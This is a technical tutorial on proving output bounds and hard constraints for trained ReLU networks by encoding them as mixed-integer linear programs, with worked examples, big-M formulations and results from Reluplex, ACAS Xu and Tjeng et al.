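# Checking trained ReLU networks with mixed-integer programming: output stability and hard constraints

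## The question and the mathematics it needs

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant to get a value z. It then outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer is a plain weighted sum. Training sets the weights and constants, after which the network is a fixed, explicit mathematical function. Verification means proving statements about that function for every input in some region, whereas testing tries a finite number of inputs. One way to verify a ReLU network, in use since 2017, is to rewrite it as an optimisation problem with yes/no variables and give that problem to a general-purpose solver.

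Electricity grid operators, for example, repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem: finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading anything. A neural network that imitates the solutions is much faster. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained such networks for several standard test grids, one of which has 39 nodes, 10 generators, 21 loads and total demand of up to 6,254 MW. They drew 100,000 demand patterns at random, computed the solution for each, and used 80% of them for training. On the remaining samples, the mean error was 0.07% of the generators' limits.

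An operator would still want to know how far the network could push a generator past its limit on any demand that might occur. The largest breach across all 100,000 samples was 51.9 MW. The solver searched the whole range of demands and found 270.6 MW, about five times as much (both figures are averages over five trained networks). The 270.6 MW figure is not strictly proven to be the maximum, because the calculation treated some neurons as permanently on or off based on their behavior on every sample.

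The *input domain* is the set of inputs for which a claim must hold. Here it is a box in which each load varies independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. More generally, it is often a polytope, a region with flat faces. A *hard constraint* is a condition that the output must meet for every input in the domain, such as a generator limit. Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, contrast hard constraints with soft ones, which are added to training as penalties and so discourage violations without ruling them out. The *worst-case violation* is the largest amount by which the network violates a constraint anywhere in the domain, and a *counterexample* is any input in the domain for which the network violates the constraint.

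### Testing from below, verification from above

Let v(x) be the network's output at input x minus the limit, so the output breaches the limit when v(x) is positive and is below it when v(x) is negative. Let v* be the largest value of v(x) over the domain. Every tested input gives a value no greater than v*, so the worst test result is a lower bound on v*. More samples can raise this bound but never lower it, and we can't determine from the samples alone how close it is to v*.

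The worst case found by sampling can be far from the true one, because random samples mostly miss the edges of a domain with many dimensions. Venzke and colleagues found their worst cases on the boundary. If 21 loads are drawn uniformly, the chance that every load falls within a tenth of its range of either end is 0.2 to the power 21, about 2 in 10^15. The worst case may not be near a corner of the box, but if it is, 100,000 samples will almost certainly miss it.

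Verification supplies a number U together with a proof that v(x) ≤ U for every x in the domain. The truth then lies between the two:

worst test result ≤ v* ≤ U.

When the lower and upper bounds are equal, they give the exact maximum of v(x), but checking the constraint often doesn't require it. As *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) points out, any upper bound at or below zero proves that the constraint holds. A single input with v(x) above zero refutes it. If the lower bound is at or below zero and the upper bound is above zero, the bounds don't settle whether the constraint holds.

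*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case for a 57-node grid. One network's worst generator violation was 0.00 on 5,000 test samples, while the verified upper bound was 2.37 per unit (power as a multiple of a reference value). The search had stopped at its 100-second time limit, so the true worst case could be anywhere from roughly zero to 2.37, and more computing time could lower the upper bound.

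### Optimisation with yes/no variables

Upper bounds of this kind come from optimisation theory, and a problem without any network in it shows how. A lorry carries 10 tonnes. Crate A weighs 6 tonnes and earns 12, crate B weighs 5 tonnes and earns 9, and loose grain can fill whatever capacity is left, at 1 per tonne. Let a be 1 if crate A goes aboard and 0 if it stays behind, let b do the same for crate B, and let s be the tonnes of grain. The task is to

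maximise 12a + 9b + s,

subject to 6a + 5b + s ≤ 10, with s ≥ 0 and with a and b each equal to 0 or 1.

If every variable could take fractional values, this would be a *linear program*, which has a linear objective and linear constraints, and efficient algorithms could solve very large instances. Because a and b must be whole numbers, it is a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), which is harder to solve because, in the worst case, a solver may have to go through the combinations of whole-number values.

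A *relaxation* is an easier problem that allows every solution of the original and some that the original forbids. Here the natural relaxation lets a and b take any value from 0 to 1. Its optimum is a = 1, b = 0.8 and s = 0, with a value of 19.2. This is not a real loading, because a crate cannot be split. But the relaxed problem also allows every real loading, so 19.2 is a proven upper bound on what a real loading can earn, and finding it took only one linear program.

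*Branch and bound* improves the bound by splitting the problem into cases. Since b came out fractional, we consider b = 0 and b = 1 separately.

- With b = 0, the relaxation gives crate A and 4 tonnes of grain, worth 16. This is a real loading and becomes the incumbent, the best solution so far.
- With b = 1, the relaxation gives a = 5/6, worth 19. The optimum of the whole problem now lies between 16 and 19.
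- Splitting the second case again, a = 1 would need 11 tonnes and is impossible, while a = 0 leaves crate B and 5 tonnes of grain, worth 14. That is less than the incumbent, so the case drops out.

No cases are left, so 16 is the proven optimum. The distance between the best solution found and the proven bound is the *optimality gap*. It was 3 after the first split and is now zero. *Optimal Sampling Design Under Logistical Constraints with Mixed Integer Programming* (2023) mentions that the solver updates the gap as it runs, so a user who stops early still has a valid bound and knows how loose it is.

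Solving five linear programs to settle four combinations of crates saves no work. The method saves work when a case's bound falls below the incumbent while many of its variables are still undecided, because one comparison then rules out every combination in that case. How often that happens depends on how tight the relaxation is. According to *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic* (2021), a tight relaxation lets the solver discard poor branches early, while a loose one pushes it towards exploring all of them.

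In a minimisation the bounds are reversed, so the relaxation bounds the optimum from below. In a worked example in the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), the initial relaxation has a value of 54 and the optimum is 66. The direction matters when reading the literature, because much of it minimises a safety margin instead of maximising a violation.

MILPs belong to a wider class, the *mixed-integer convex programs*, which are convex once the whole-number requirement is dropped. Convexity means, roughly, that any solution that is best among its neighbours is also best overall. If the lorry's fuel cost grew with the square of its load, the objective would no longer be linear, but the relaxed problem would still be convex. Branch and bound would work as before, solving convex programs instead of linear ones. In verification, the relaxed problem is likewise convex but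 not linear when the input domain is a ball instead of a box.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every claim. In the lorry example, the first relaxation proves that no loading earns more than 20, because its upper bound is 19.2. It is also true that no loading earns more than 17, but the relaxation alone cannot prove this, because it allows a loading with four fifths of a crate that appears to refute the claim. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such false alarms spurious counterexamples. A method that stops at the relaxation is therefore sound but incomplete. Branch and bound makes it complete by splitting the problem into cases, which removes the false alarm.

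By contrast, any counterexample that sampling finds is real, but sampling can miss counterexamples. A verifier that certifies a network because 100,000 samples showed no violation is therefore unsound.

Both definitions assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) says only that several well-known tools "are claimed to be" sound and complete.

### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

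Branch and bound applies to ReLU networks because each neuron has only two modes. It either passes z along (on, when z is positive) or outputs zero (off, when z is negative). Both operations are linear, and weighted sums of linear formulas are linear, so once every neuron's mode is fixed, the whole network is one linear formula (strictly, an affine one, since it may include a constant). Both modes output zero at z = 0, so the pieces join without jumps.

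The network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, is small enough to analyze by hand. Its domain is a square. Each neuron has z = 0 along one diagonal, and the two diagonals divide the square into four triangles.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Part of the square | Output y | Largest y there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | top | x1 + x2 | 2 |
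| off | on | bottom | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | left | 0 | 0 |

Solving four small linear programs, one for each row, shows that the maximum is 2. The network reaches this maximum along the whole right-hand edge, where x1 = 1. A constraint y ≤ 1.5 would have a worst-case violation of 0.5, and the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample.

Each neuron is either on or off, so a network with k neurons has at most 2^k on/off patterns. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that each pattern holds on a convex region of inputs, and that a single layer with no more neurons than inputs generally produces all 2^k patterns. The power-grid networks of Venzke and colleagues had three hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so they have at most 2^150 patterns, about 10^45.

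Typical networks stay well below that. Hanin and Rolnick's heuristic for networks with random starting weights is that the average number of patterns is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, divided by the factorial of the number of inputs. In their experiments, which counted regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space, training did not change the count much. For 150 neurons and 21 inputs, the heuristic gives about 10^26 patterns, which is far fewer but still too many to enumerate. A general way around this difficulty is unlikely, because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. No known algorithm avoids exponential time on the hardest instances, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

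The rest of the problem must also be linear for the whole to be a MILP. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, requires a domain made of polyhedra and a property built from linear conditions. The solver can then search for any counterexample or, as *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) notes, maximise the violation.

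### Three meanings of "stable"

The literature uses one word for three unrelated things.

*Output stability* is a proven limit on how much the output can change when the input changes by a given amount. The usual measure is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. In the two-neuron example, if neither input changes by more than 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2.

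*Closed-loop stability* means that a physical system controlled by the network settles at its target state. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Good output stability does not imply closed-loop stability. For example, a controller that always outputs zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it cannot keep a pendulum balanced upright.

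A neuron is *stable* on an input domain if a proof shows that it is always on or always off there. On the full square, both neurons of the example are unstable, since z runs from −2 to 2. On the smaller domain where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.4 and 0.4, z stays between 0.1 and 1.4 for both neurons, so both are always on and the network equals 2·x1, with no case distinction needed. According to *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026), the standard exact methods use one yes/no variable for each unstable neuron and none for stable ones, so proving a neuron stable halves the number of on/off patterns left to consider.

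Because of the shortcut in the power-grid calculation, 270.6 MW is not a proven worst case. Venzke and colleagues fixed the state of neurons that stayed on or stayed off across all training and test samples. On average, they fixed 17.1% of the network's neurons as always on and 39.4% as always off. If one of those neurons switches somewhere between the samples, the program does not match the network there, and the true worst case could be larger. Running the network on the demand that the solver returned would confirm a breach of 270.6 MW, but it could not rule out a larger one.

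## Writing a trained network as a mixed-integer program (2017)

A neuron's output, max(0, z), is not linear, so it can't go directly into a MILP. The standard fix is to give each neuron a yes/no variable for its mode and add a few linear inequalities that tie the neuron's output to that mode.

### Four inequalities for one neuron

Take a neuron with weighted sum z and output h, so that h should equal max(0, z). Suppose we already have *neuron bounds*, which are proven limits l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the domain. Interval arithmetic on the weights gives rough ones. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable. The *big-M formulation* describes it with a variable b, which is 1 for on and 0 for off:

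h ≥ 0,

h ≥ z,

h ≤ z − l(1 − b),

h ≤ u·b.

Checking both values of b shows that these inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly.

- With b = 1, the inequality h ≤ z − l(1 − b) becomes h ≤ z. Since h ≥ z as well, h equals z. The condition h ≥ 0 then limits this case to inputs where z is zero or positive, and h ≤ u holds anyway.
- With b = 0, the inequality h ≤ u·b becomes h ≤ 0. Since h ≥ 0 as well, h equals 0. The condition h ≥ z then limits this case to inputs where z is zero or negative, and 0 ≤ z − l holds anyway.

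At z = 0 the solver may choose either value of b, and both give h = 0. A stable neuron needs neither b nor the four inequalities, because h = z or h = 0 describes it completely. *EnerGNN* (2026), which uses a trained network as the objective of combinatorial problems, still uses these inequalities and treats stable neurons the same way.

The name comes from the letter M, which optimisers use for a constant large enough to switch an inequality off. Here the constants are −l and u. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) notes that overly large constants cause numerical trouble and that the formulation is invalid if they are too small. The method also needs a bounded domain because, in general, suitable constants are certain to exist only if the domain limits every input (Sälzer and Lange, 2022, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*). Many solvers also accept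 *indicator constraints*, such as "if b = 0, then h ≤ 0", and compute the constants themselves.

### From one neuron to a whole network

To encode a network, we write the four inequalities for every unstable neuron. The weighted sums in the first layer use the inputs x, and those in each later layer use the h variables of the layer before it. We also add the linear constraints that define the domain of x. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last layer's h variables.

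Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, proved that for any target set that linear constraints can describe, some input in the domain produces an output in the set if and only if the combined constraints have a solution. Running the network on such an input gives a value for every variable, and the x values of any solution are an input that produces the required output.

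*Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) describes a practical advantage of the encoding, which is that a solution is easy to find, unlike in many big-M problems. Unless the task restricts the output, every input in the domain extends to a full solution, so the worst test result can serve as the first incumbent. An arbitrary choice of on/off values may have no solution, because there may be no input in the domain that produces that pattern.

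Other operations and conditions fit into the same framework.

Image networks often contain max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values. To encode m = max(a1, …, at), we require m to be at least as large as every ai. We then add a 0/1 variable for each ai, require exactly one of these variables to be 1, and require m to be no larger than the ai whose variable is 1.

An absolute value can be encoded with linear inequalities alone if the objective minimises it. Suppose the task is to find the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. For each change e, the program needs only a variable d with d ≥ e and d ≥ −e, because minimising d makes it equal |e|. If the objective favours larger values of d instead, d can exceed |e|. The encoding then needs a yes/no variable for the sign of e, or equivalently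 |e| = ReLU(e) + ReLU(−e).

**Class A beats class B.** A classifier computes one score per class and usually picks the highest. Class A beats class B when their scores satisfy the linear condition sA ≥ sB. To prove that A wins throughout the domain, we can maximise sB − sA for each rival B and check that every maximum is negative.

Many classifiers convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax isn't linear, but *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) shows that the denominators cancel when we compare two classes. Class A is at least α times as probable as class B exactly when their scores satisfy the linear constraint sA ≥ sB + ln α. For α = 3, A's score must be at least about 1.10 higher than B's.

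Cheng and colleagues also encode the condition that k or more other classes score at least as high as class m. Each other class i gets a binary variable ci, and these variables must sum to at least k. The constraint si ≥ sm − M(1 − ci) enforces the score comparison only for classes with ci = 1.

### The two-neuron example in full

For the network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, each weighted sum runs from −2 to 2. So l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The MILP is to maximise h1 + h2 subject to −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and

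h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − b1), h1 ≤ 2·b1,

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − b2), h2 ≤ 2·b2,

with b1 and b2 each equal to 0 or 1.

Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 2.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron's output by 2, so it gives y ≤ 4, which doesn't settle the claim. The bound is loose because it treats the neurons separately, although x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 can't both be 2 at the same input.

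The relaxation gives a tighter bound. Adding the two upper limits on h1 cancels b1 and gives 2·h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2. So h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, and likewise h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. The sum is at most x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The relaxation attains this value at the input (1, 0), with b1 = b2 = 0.75 and h1 = h2 = 1.5. The claim is still open, but running the network on (1, 0) gives 1 from each neuron and a real output of 2, which becomes the incumbent.

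Branch and bound now splits on neuron 1.

- If neuron 1 is off, then h1 = 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The relaxation of neuron 2 allows at most (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which reaches 2 at (1, −1). No input in this case can beat the incumbent, so the case is closed.
- If neuron 1 is on, then h1 = x1 + x2. The total is at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1). This case needs another split.

Splitting the open case on neuron 2 leaves no relaxed neurons. If neuron 2 is off, the output is x1 + x2, which is at most 2. If it is on, the output is 2·x1, which is also at most 2.

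| Case | Proven upper bound | Input where the relaxation attains it | True output there |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split | 3 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| neuron 1 off | 2 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| neuron 1 on | 3 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| both on | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |

The maximum is therefore exactly 2, so y ≤ 2.5 holds. Only the exact calculation of the three proves this. With neuron 1 off, the solver never had to determine whether neuron 2 was on or off.

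The same example shows why the constants matter. If we replace −l and u by a single constant M of 2 or more, the first relaxation gives a bound of M + 1, which is 101 when M = 100. The case with neuron 1 off then has a bound of 51 instead of 2, so the solver has to split it as well and solves seven linear programs instead of five. With M = 0.5, the constraints exclude every input for which |x1| + |x2| is greater than 0.5, and the solver would report an incorrect maximum of 1.

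The first relaxation here gives 3 even with the best possible l and u. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the big-M formulation as compact but weak when the bounds are loose, and contrasts it with a larger, tighter formulation.

### Who used the encoding, and for what

Several groups published this encoding in 2017 for different purposes, but the idea was older. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) describe the use of yes/no variables for piecewise-linear functions as standard in optimisation. Fischetti and Jo write that they cannot claim the model is new because another group had independently proposed a similar one to count a network's linear regions.

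Cheng and colleagues wanted a single number to measure how much disturbance a classifier tolerates. For each class, they considered all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a chosen level of confidence, and looked for the smallest disturbance that makes the network lose confidence on any of them. In their experiments, the network lost confidence when at least two other classes became at least as probable as the original one. The program contains the network twice, once for the original input and once for the disturbed one, which doubles the number of neurons whose on/off state the solver must determine.

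That made the problem computationally demanding. They report the full calculation only for networks with up to 70 hidden neurons. They also tested an easier question, whether a given disturbance could affect one particular image. On an image network with 200 hidden neurons, seven of ten such queries ran past the one-hour limit when every constant was 10,000. Combining tighter constants with a rule for branching on early layers first reduced that to two.

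Lomuscio and Maganti looked for bugs in a network they had trained to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. When the cart is near the left end of its track, the controller should clearly favor pushing right. In under a second, the solver found a counterexample in which the cart was near the left end and moving left, but the controller still pushed left. The solver also proved that the controller meets three other specifications.

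Fischetti and Jo searched for the smallest change to an image of a handwritten digit that would make the network classify it as a different digit. They required the wrong digit's output to be at least 20% larger than any other, and changing two or three pixels was often enough. On networks with 24 hidden neurons, a standard solver solved every instance, in a second on average. On networks with 70, it solved 7% of instances within five minutes, and the average optimality gap was 71.8%. Computing tighter bounds on the neurons beforehand raised the share solved to 67%.

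Dutta and colleagues computed the full range of a network's output, which includes, for example, the strongest command a controller could send to a motor. Their tool, Sherlock, alternates between a fast local search and the MILP. The search starts from one input and moves to inputs with higher outputs until it can't improve further. The MILP is then solved without an objective, only to check whether any input gives an output at least 0.001 higher. If one does, the search starts again from that input. If not, the maximum lies within 0.001 of the best value found.

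In the two-neuron example, suppose the search starts at (−0.5, 0). Both neurons are off there and the output is 0 at every nearby input, so the search can't move. Solving the MILP with the constraint y ≥ 0.001 might return (0.3, 0), where y = 0.6. The search climbs from there to 2. The MILP then has no solution with y ≥ 2.001, so the maximum is between 2 and 2.001.

The times that these four groups report don't follow the size of the network.

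| Source | Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lomuscio and Maganti | counterexample for the cart controller | 4 | 48 | under 1 s |
| Lomuscio and Maganti | hardest query on a two-link swinging arm | 6 | 232 | 47 s |
| Cheng and colleagues | smallest disturbance, highway driving game | 60 | 70 | 37 min, run 360-fold in parallel |
| Fischetti and Jo | smallest change to a digit image | 784 | 70 | 7% solved in 5 min |
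| Dutta and colleagues | output range, network trained on a known function | 2 | 1,500 | 9 min 48 s |
| Dutta and colleagues | output range, random weights, half of them zero | 10 | 250 | none of 100 solved in 20 min |

The rows differ in task, computer and solver version, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Sherlock handled a trained network with 1,500 neurons and two inputs, but failed on random networks a sixth of that size with ten inputs. Difficulty depends on the number of inputs, the weights and the question being checked, as well as the number of neurons.

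### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) took a different approach and introduced the test case that later verifiers have used most often for comparison, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks approximates the table in less than 3 megabytes, with one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

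Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six hidden layers contain 300 ReLU neurons in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had certified earlier versions of the system partly through 1.5 million simulated encounters.

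Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, and uses no yes/no variables. It keeps z and h as separate variables for each neuron and at first does not require h to equal max(0, z). It repairs variables that lie outside their bounds, then neurons that violate this equation, and one repair may undo another. If the same neuron needs repair five times, the algorithm splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, improved bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

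They tested ten safety properties, some on a single network and some on many.

- Six properties held on every network tested. Two of these say that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, under certain conditions, and Katz and colleagues proved each of them for 42 networks.
- One property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The proof succeeded for 41 networks and timed out for the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total.
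- One property says that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory for a distant, slow intruder. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the developers judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.
- One property produced a counterexample that confirmed a discrepancy with the original table, which simulations had also shown. The developers planned to retrain that network.
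- One property timed out on the only network tested.

These properties concern single pieces of advice. None of them proves that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision.

Katz and colleagues also ran eight simpler queries on Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, using a big-M encoding. Reluplex solved all eight, in at most 93 seconds each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. This result is weaker evidence against MILP than it looks, because the encoding used "a very large positive constant" for M. As the two-neuron example shows, such a constant makes the relaxation nearly useless unless the solver's preprocessing tightens it.

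Other comparisons had the opposite result, and in each paper the tool built by its own authors performed better. Dutta and colleagues found Reluplex slower than their tool, Sherlock, on most of their networks, and it timed out on four of the six trained ones. But Reluplex gives yes/no answers rather than ranges, so they had to query it repeatedly with smaller and smaller intervals. Many of its runs also ended in a software error.

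### Why verification is NP-hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by turning 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of three-part clauses such as "p or q or not r". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not r" becomes 1 − r. If the three parts of a clause have values q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

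t = 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

For each clause, t is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if all three are false. The output is the sum of t over all n clauses, so it reaches n exactly when every clause is true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches n could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

There is a complication, because a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5, and the network counts every clause as satisfied, even in a formula that no true/false choice satisfies. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with an extra pair of neurons for each variable x, which compute

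max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a small number ε, and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But x = 0.5 gives 0, which meets the requirement. Requiring the result to equal ε exactly would work, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

Sälzer and Lange found and repaired the flaw in this part of the proof. They also filled a gap in the proof that the problem belongs to NP, which requires that a short certificate can confirm every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate but did not show that it could always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern instead, because a linear program can then check whether a suitable input exists. The theorem still holds, and they showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

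### What hardness means for a particular network

NP-hardness concerns algorithms that must handle every network, so it doesn't determine how long a given network will take to check. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit. By the same reasoning, a network with ten unstable neurons needs at most 1,024 linear programs, however many stable neurons it has.

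Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor is also NP-hard. Interval arithmetic and relaxations are fast because they don't guarantee how close their results are to the true value. Froese and colleagues also showed that having few inputs only partly reduces the difficulty. Under standard assumptions, the running time depends on the network size raised to a power that must grow with the number of inputs.

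Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the hard cases do not all depend on precise weights such as those in the 3-SAT construction. He adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight and constant. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed in this way. By contrast, noise of this kind helps to explain why the simplex algorithm is fast in practice despite bad worst cases. In the theorem, an adversary chooses the networks before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

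For trained networks, the evidence is experimental, and difficulty varies widely even within one network. Katz and colleagues proved, for one input to one ACAS Xu network, that the network's advice stays the same if each input value changes by no more than a given limit. The proof took 6 seconds for a limit of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a limit of 0.1.

The choice of algorithm can matter as much. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) compares several verifiers on the property that limits the "clear of conflict" score for a distant, slow intruder. On the first of the 45 networks, Reluplex took 1,875 seconds, while ReluVal, a later verifier based on interval bounds, took 0.17 seconds.

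## Bounding each neuron before solving (2017–2019)

A MILP verifier can save a great deal of time by computing tight bounds l and u on each neuron before its main search starts. Any valid bounds give a correct encoding, but they affect the running time because they determine how loose the relaxation is and whether the neuron needs a yes/no variable.

For any l and u, cancelling b between the two upper limits of the big-M formulation, as in the two-neuron example, gives

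h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is a straight line that rises from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. Between those points it lies above the true ReLU, and the error is largest at z = 0, where the relaxation allows an output of −l·u/(u − l) instead of 0. This error is 1 with bounds of ±2 and 5 with bounds of ±10.

In the two-neuron example, using ±10 instead of ±2 raises the first upper bound from 3 to 11.

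Indicator constraints need no explicit constants, but according to *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019), they tend to produce problems that are very hard even for the best solvers.

### Three ways to compute the bounds

All three methods usually work forward from the input, because the bounds on one layer depend on those of the layers before it.

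Interval arithmetic requires the least computation because it uses only matrix operations. To find the upper limit on z, it uses the upper limit of every incoming value with a positive weight and the lower limit of every one with a negative weight. For the lower limit on z, it reverses the choice. In the first layer, the result is exact if the domain is a box, since each input can reach its extreme independently of the others. In later layers, interval arithmetic ignores the dependence between the incoming values, as it did for the output of the two-neuron example, and the errors grow from layer to layer.

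A linear program can take the dependence into account by including all the earlier layers, with their yes/no variables relaxed. For each neuron, one program maximises z and another minimises it, so a network with 4,800 neurons needs about 9,600 linear programs. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that the computation required scales badly with deep and large networks.

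Keeping the yes/no variables and solving two full MILPs per neuron gives the tightest possible bounds if both searches finish. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons in the earlier layers, so neurons deep in the network can take a very long time to bound. Stopping a search early still gives a valid bound.

The two-neuron example shows the benefit of the extra work. Suppose its output y feeds one more neuron, ReLU(y − c), where c is a positive constant. This neuron is always off if y never exceeds c. Otherwise it is unstable, because y can also be 0.

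| Method | Proven upper limit on y | c = 3.5 | c = 2.5 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| interval arithmetic | 4 | unstable | unstable | unstable |
| linear program | 3 | always off | unstable | unstable |
| full MILP | 2 | always off | always off | unstable |

For c = 3.5, the linear program removes a yes/no variable that interval arithmetic leaves in the problem. For c = 2.5, only the full MILP removes it. For c = 1.5, the neuron switches on for some inputs, so no method can remove the variable.

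### The verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used the two faster methods in sequence. Their verifier starts with interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for neurons not yet proved stable. It skips a neuron's second linear program if the first proves the neuron stable. This *progressive tightening* saves time without weakening the mixed-integer program, because tighter bounds would not change a stable neuron's encoding.

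They tested image classifiers on two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each test image, they checked whether changing each pixel by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make the network choose a wrong class. The input domain is therefore a small box around one image, and many neurons that switch on and off over the set of all images are stable within that box. The bounds also let the verifier drop a class from consideration if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another class.

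Most of the networks had been trained to resist such changes. For a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1, the verifier found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the other 95.62% safe. Tjeng and colleagues describe this as the first exact result of its kind for an MNIST classifier. The 4.38% includes images that the network misclassifies without any change. The best earlier method had shown only that this share was at most 5.82%. Checking the whole test set took about 10 hours on eight processors.

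The verifier also determined whether each test image had a counterexample for three networks with the same architecture, trained for changes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.4, it found counterexamples for 48.98% of images, whereas a strong gradient-based attack found them for only 39.22%. Relying on the attack alone would have meant wrongly counting almost a tenth of all test images as safe.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the test on the network with 4,804 ReLUs. The times are averages per image.

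| Version | Computing bounds | Main search | Cases explored | Images timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 | none |
| linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 | none |
| bounds valid for all images, not just those near the test image | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| one symmetric constant M per neuron instead of l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3.00% |

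Progressive tightening halved the total time, but the other two changes made much more difference. Bounds that hold for every possible image have to be computed only once (this took an hour, which the table leaves out), but they made the main search about 700 times longer. A symmetric constant replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 10, this raises the relaxation's largest error from about 0.1 to 5.

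With the complete verifier, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching, the search step that takes exponential time in the worst case. Computing bounds took nearly all the time.

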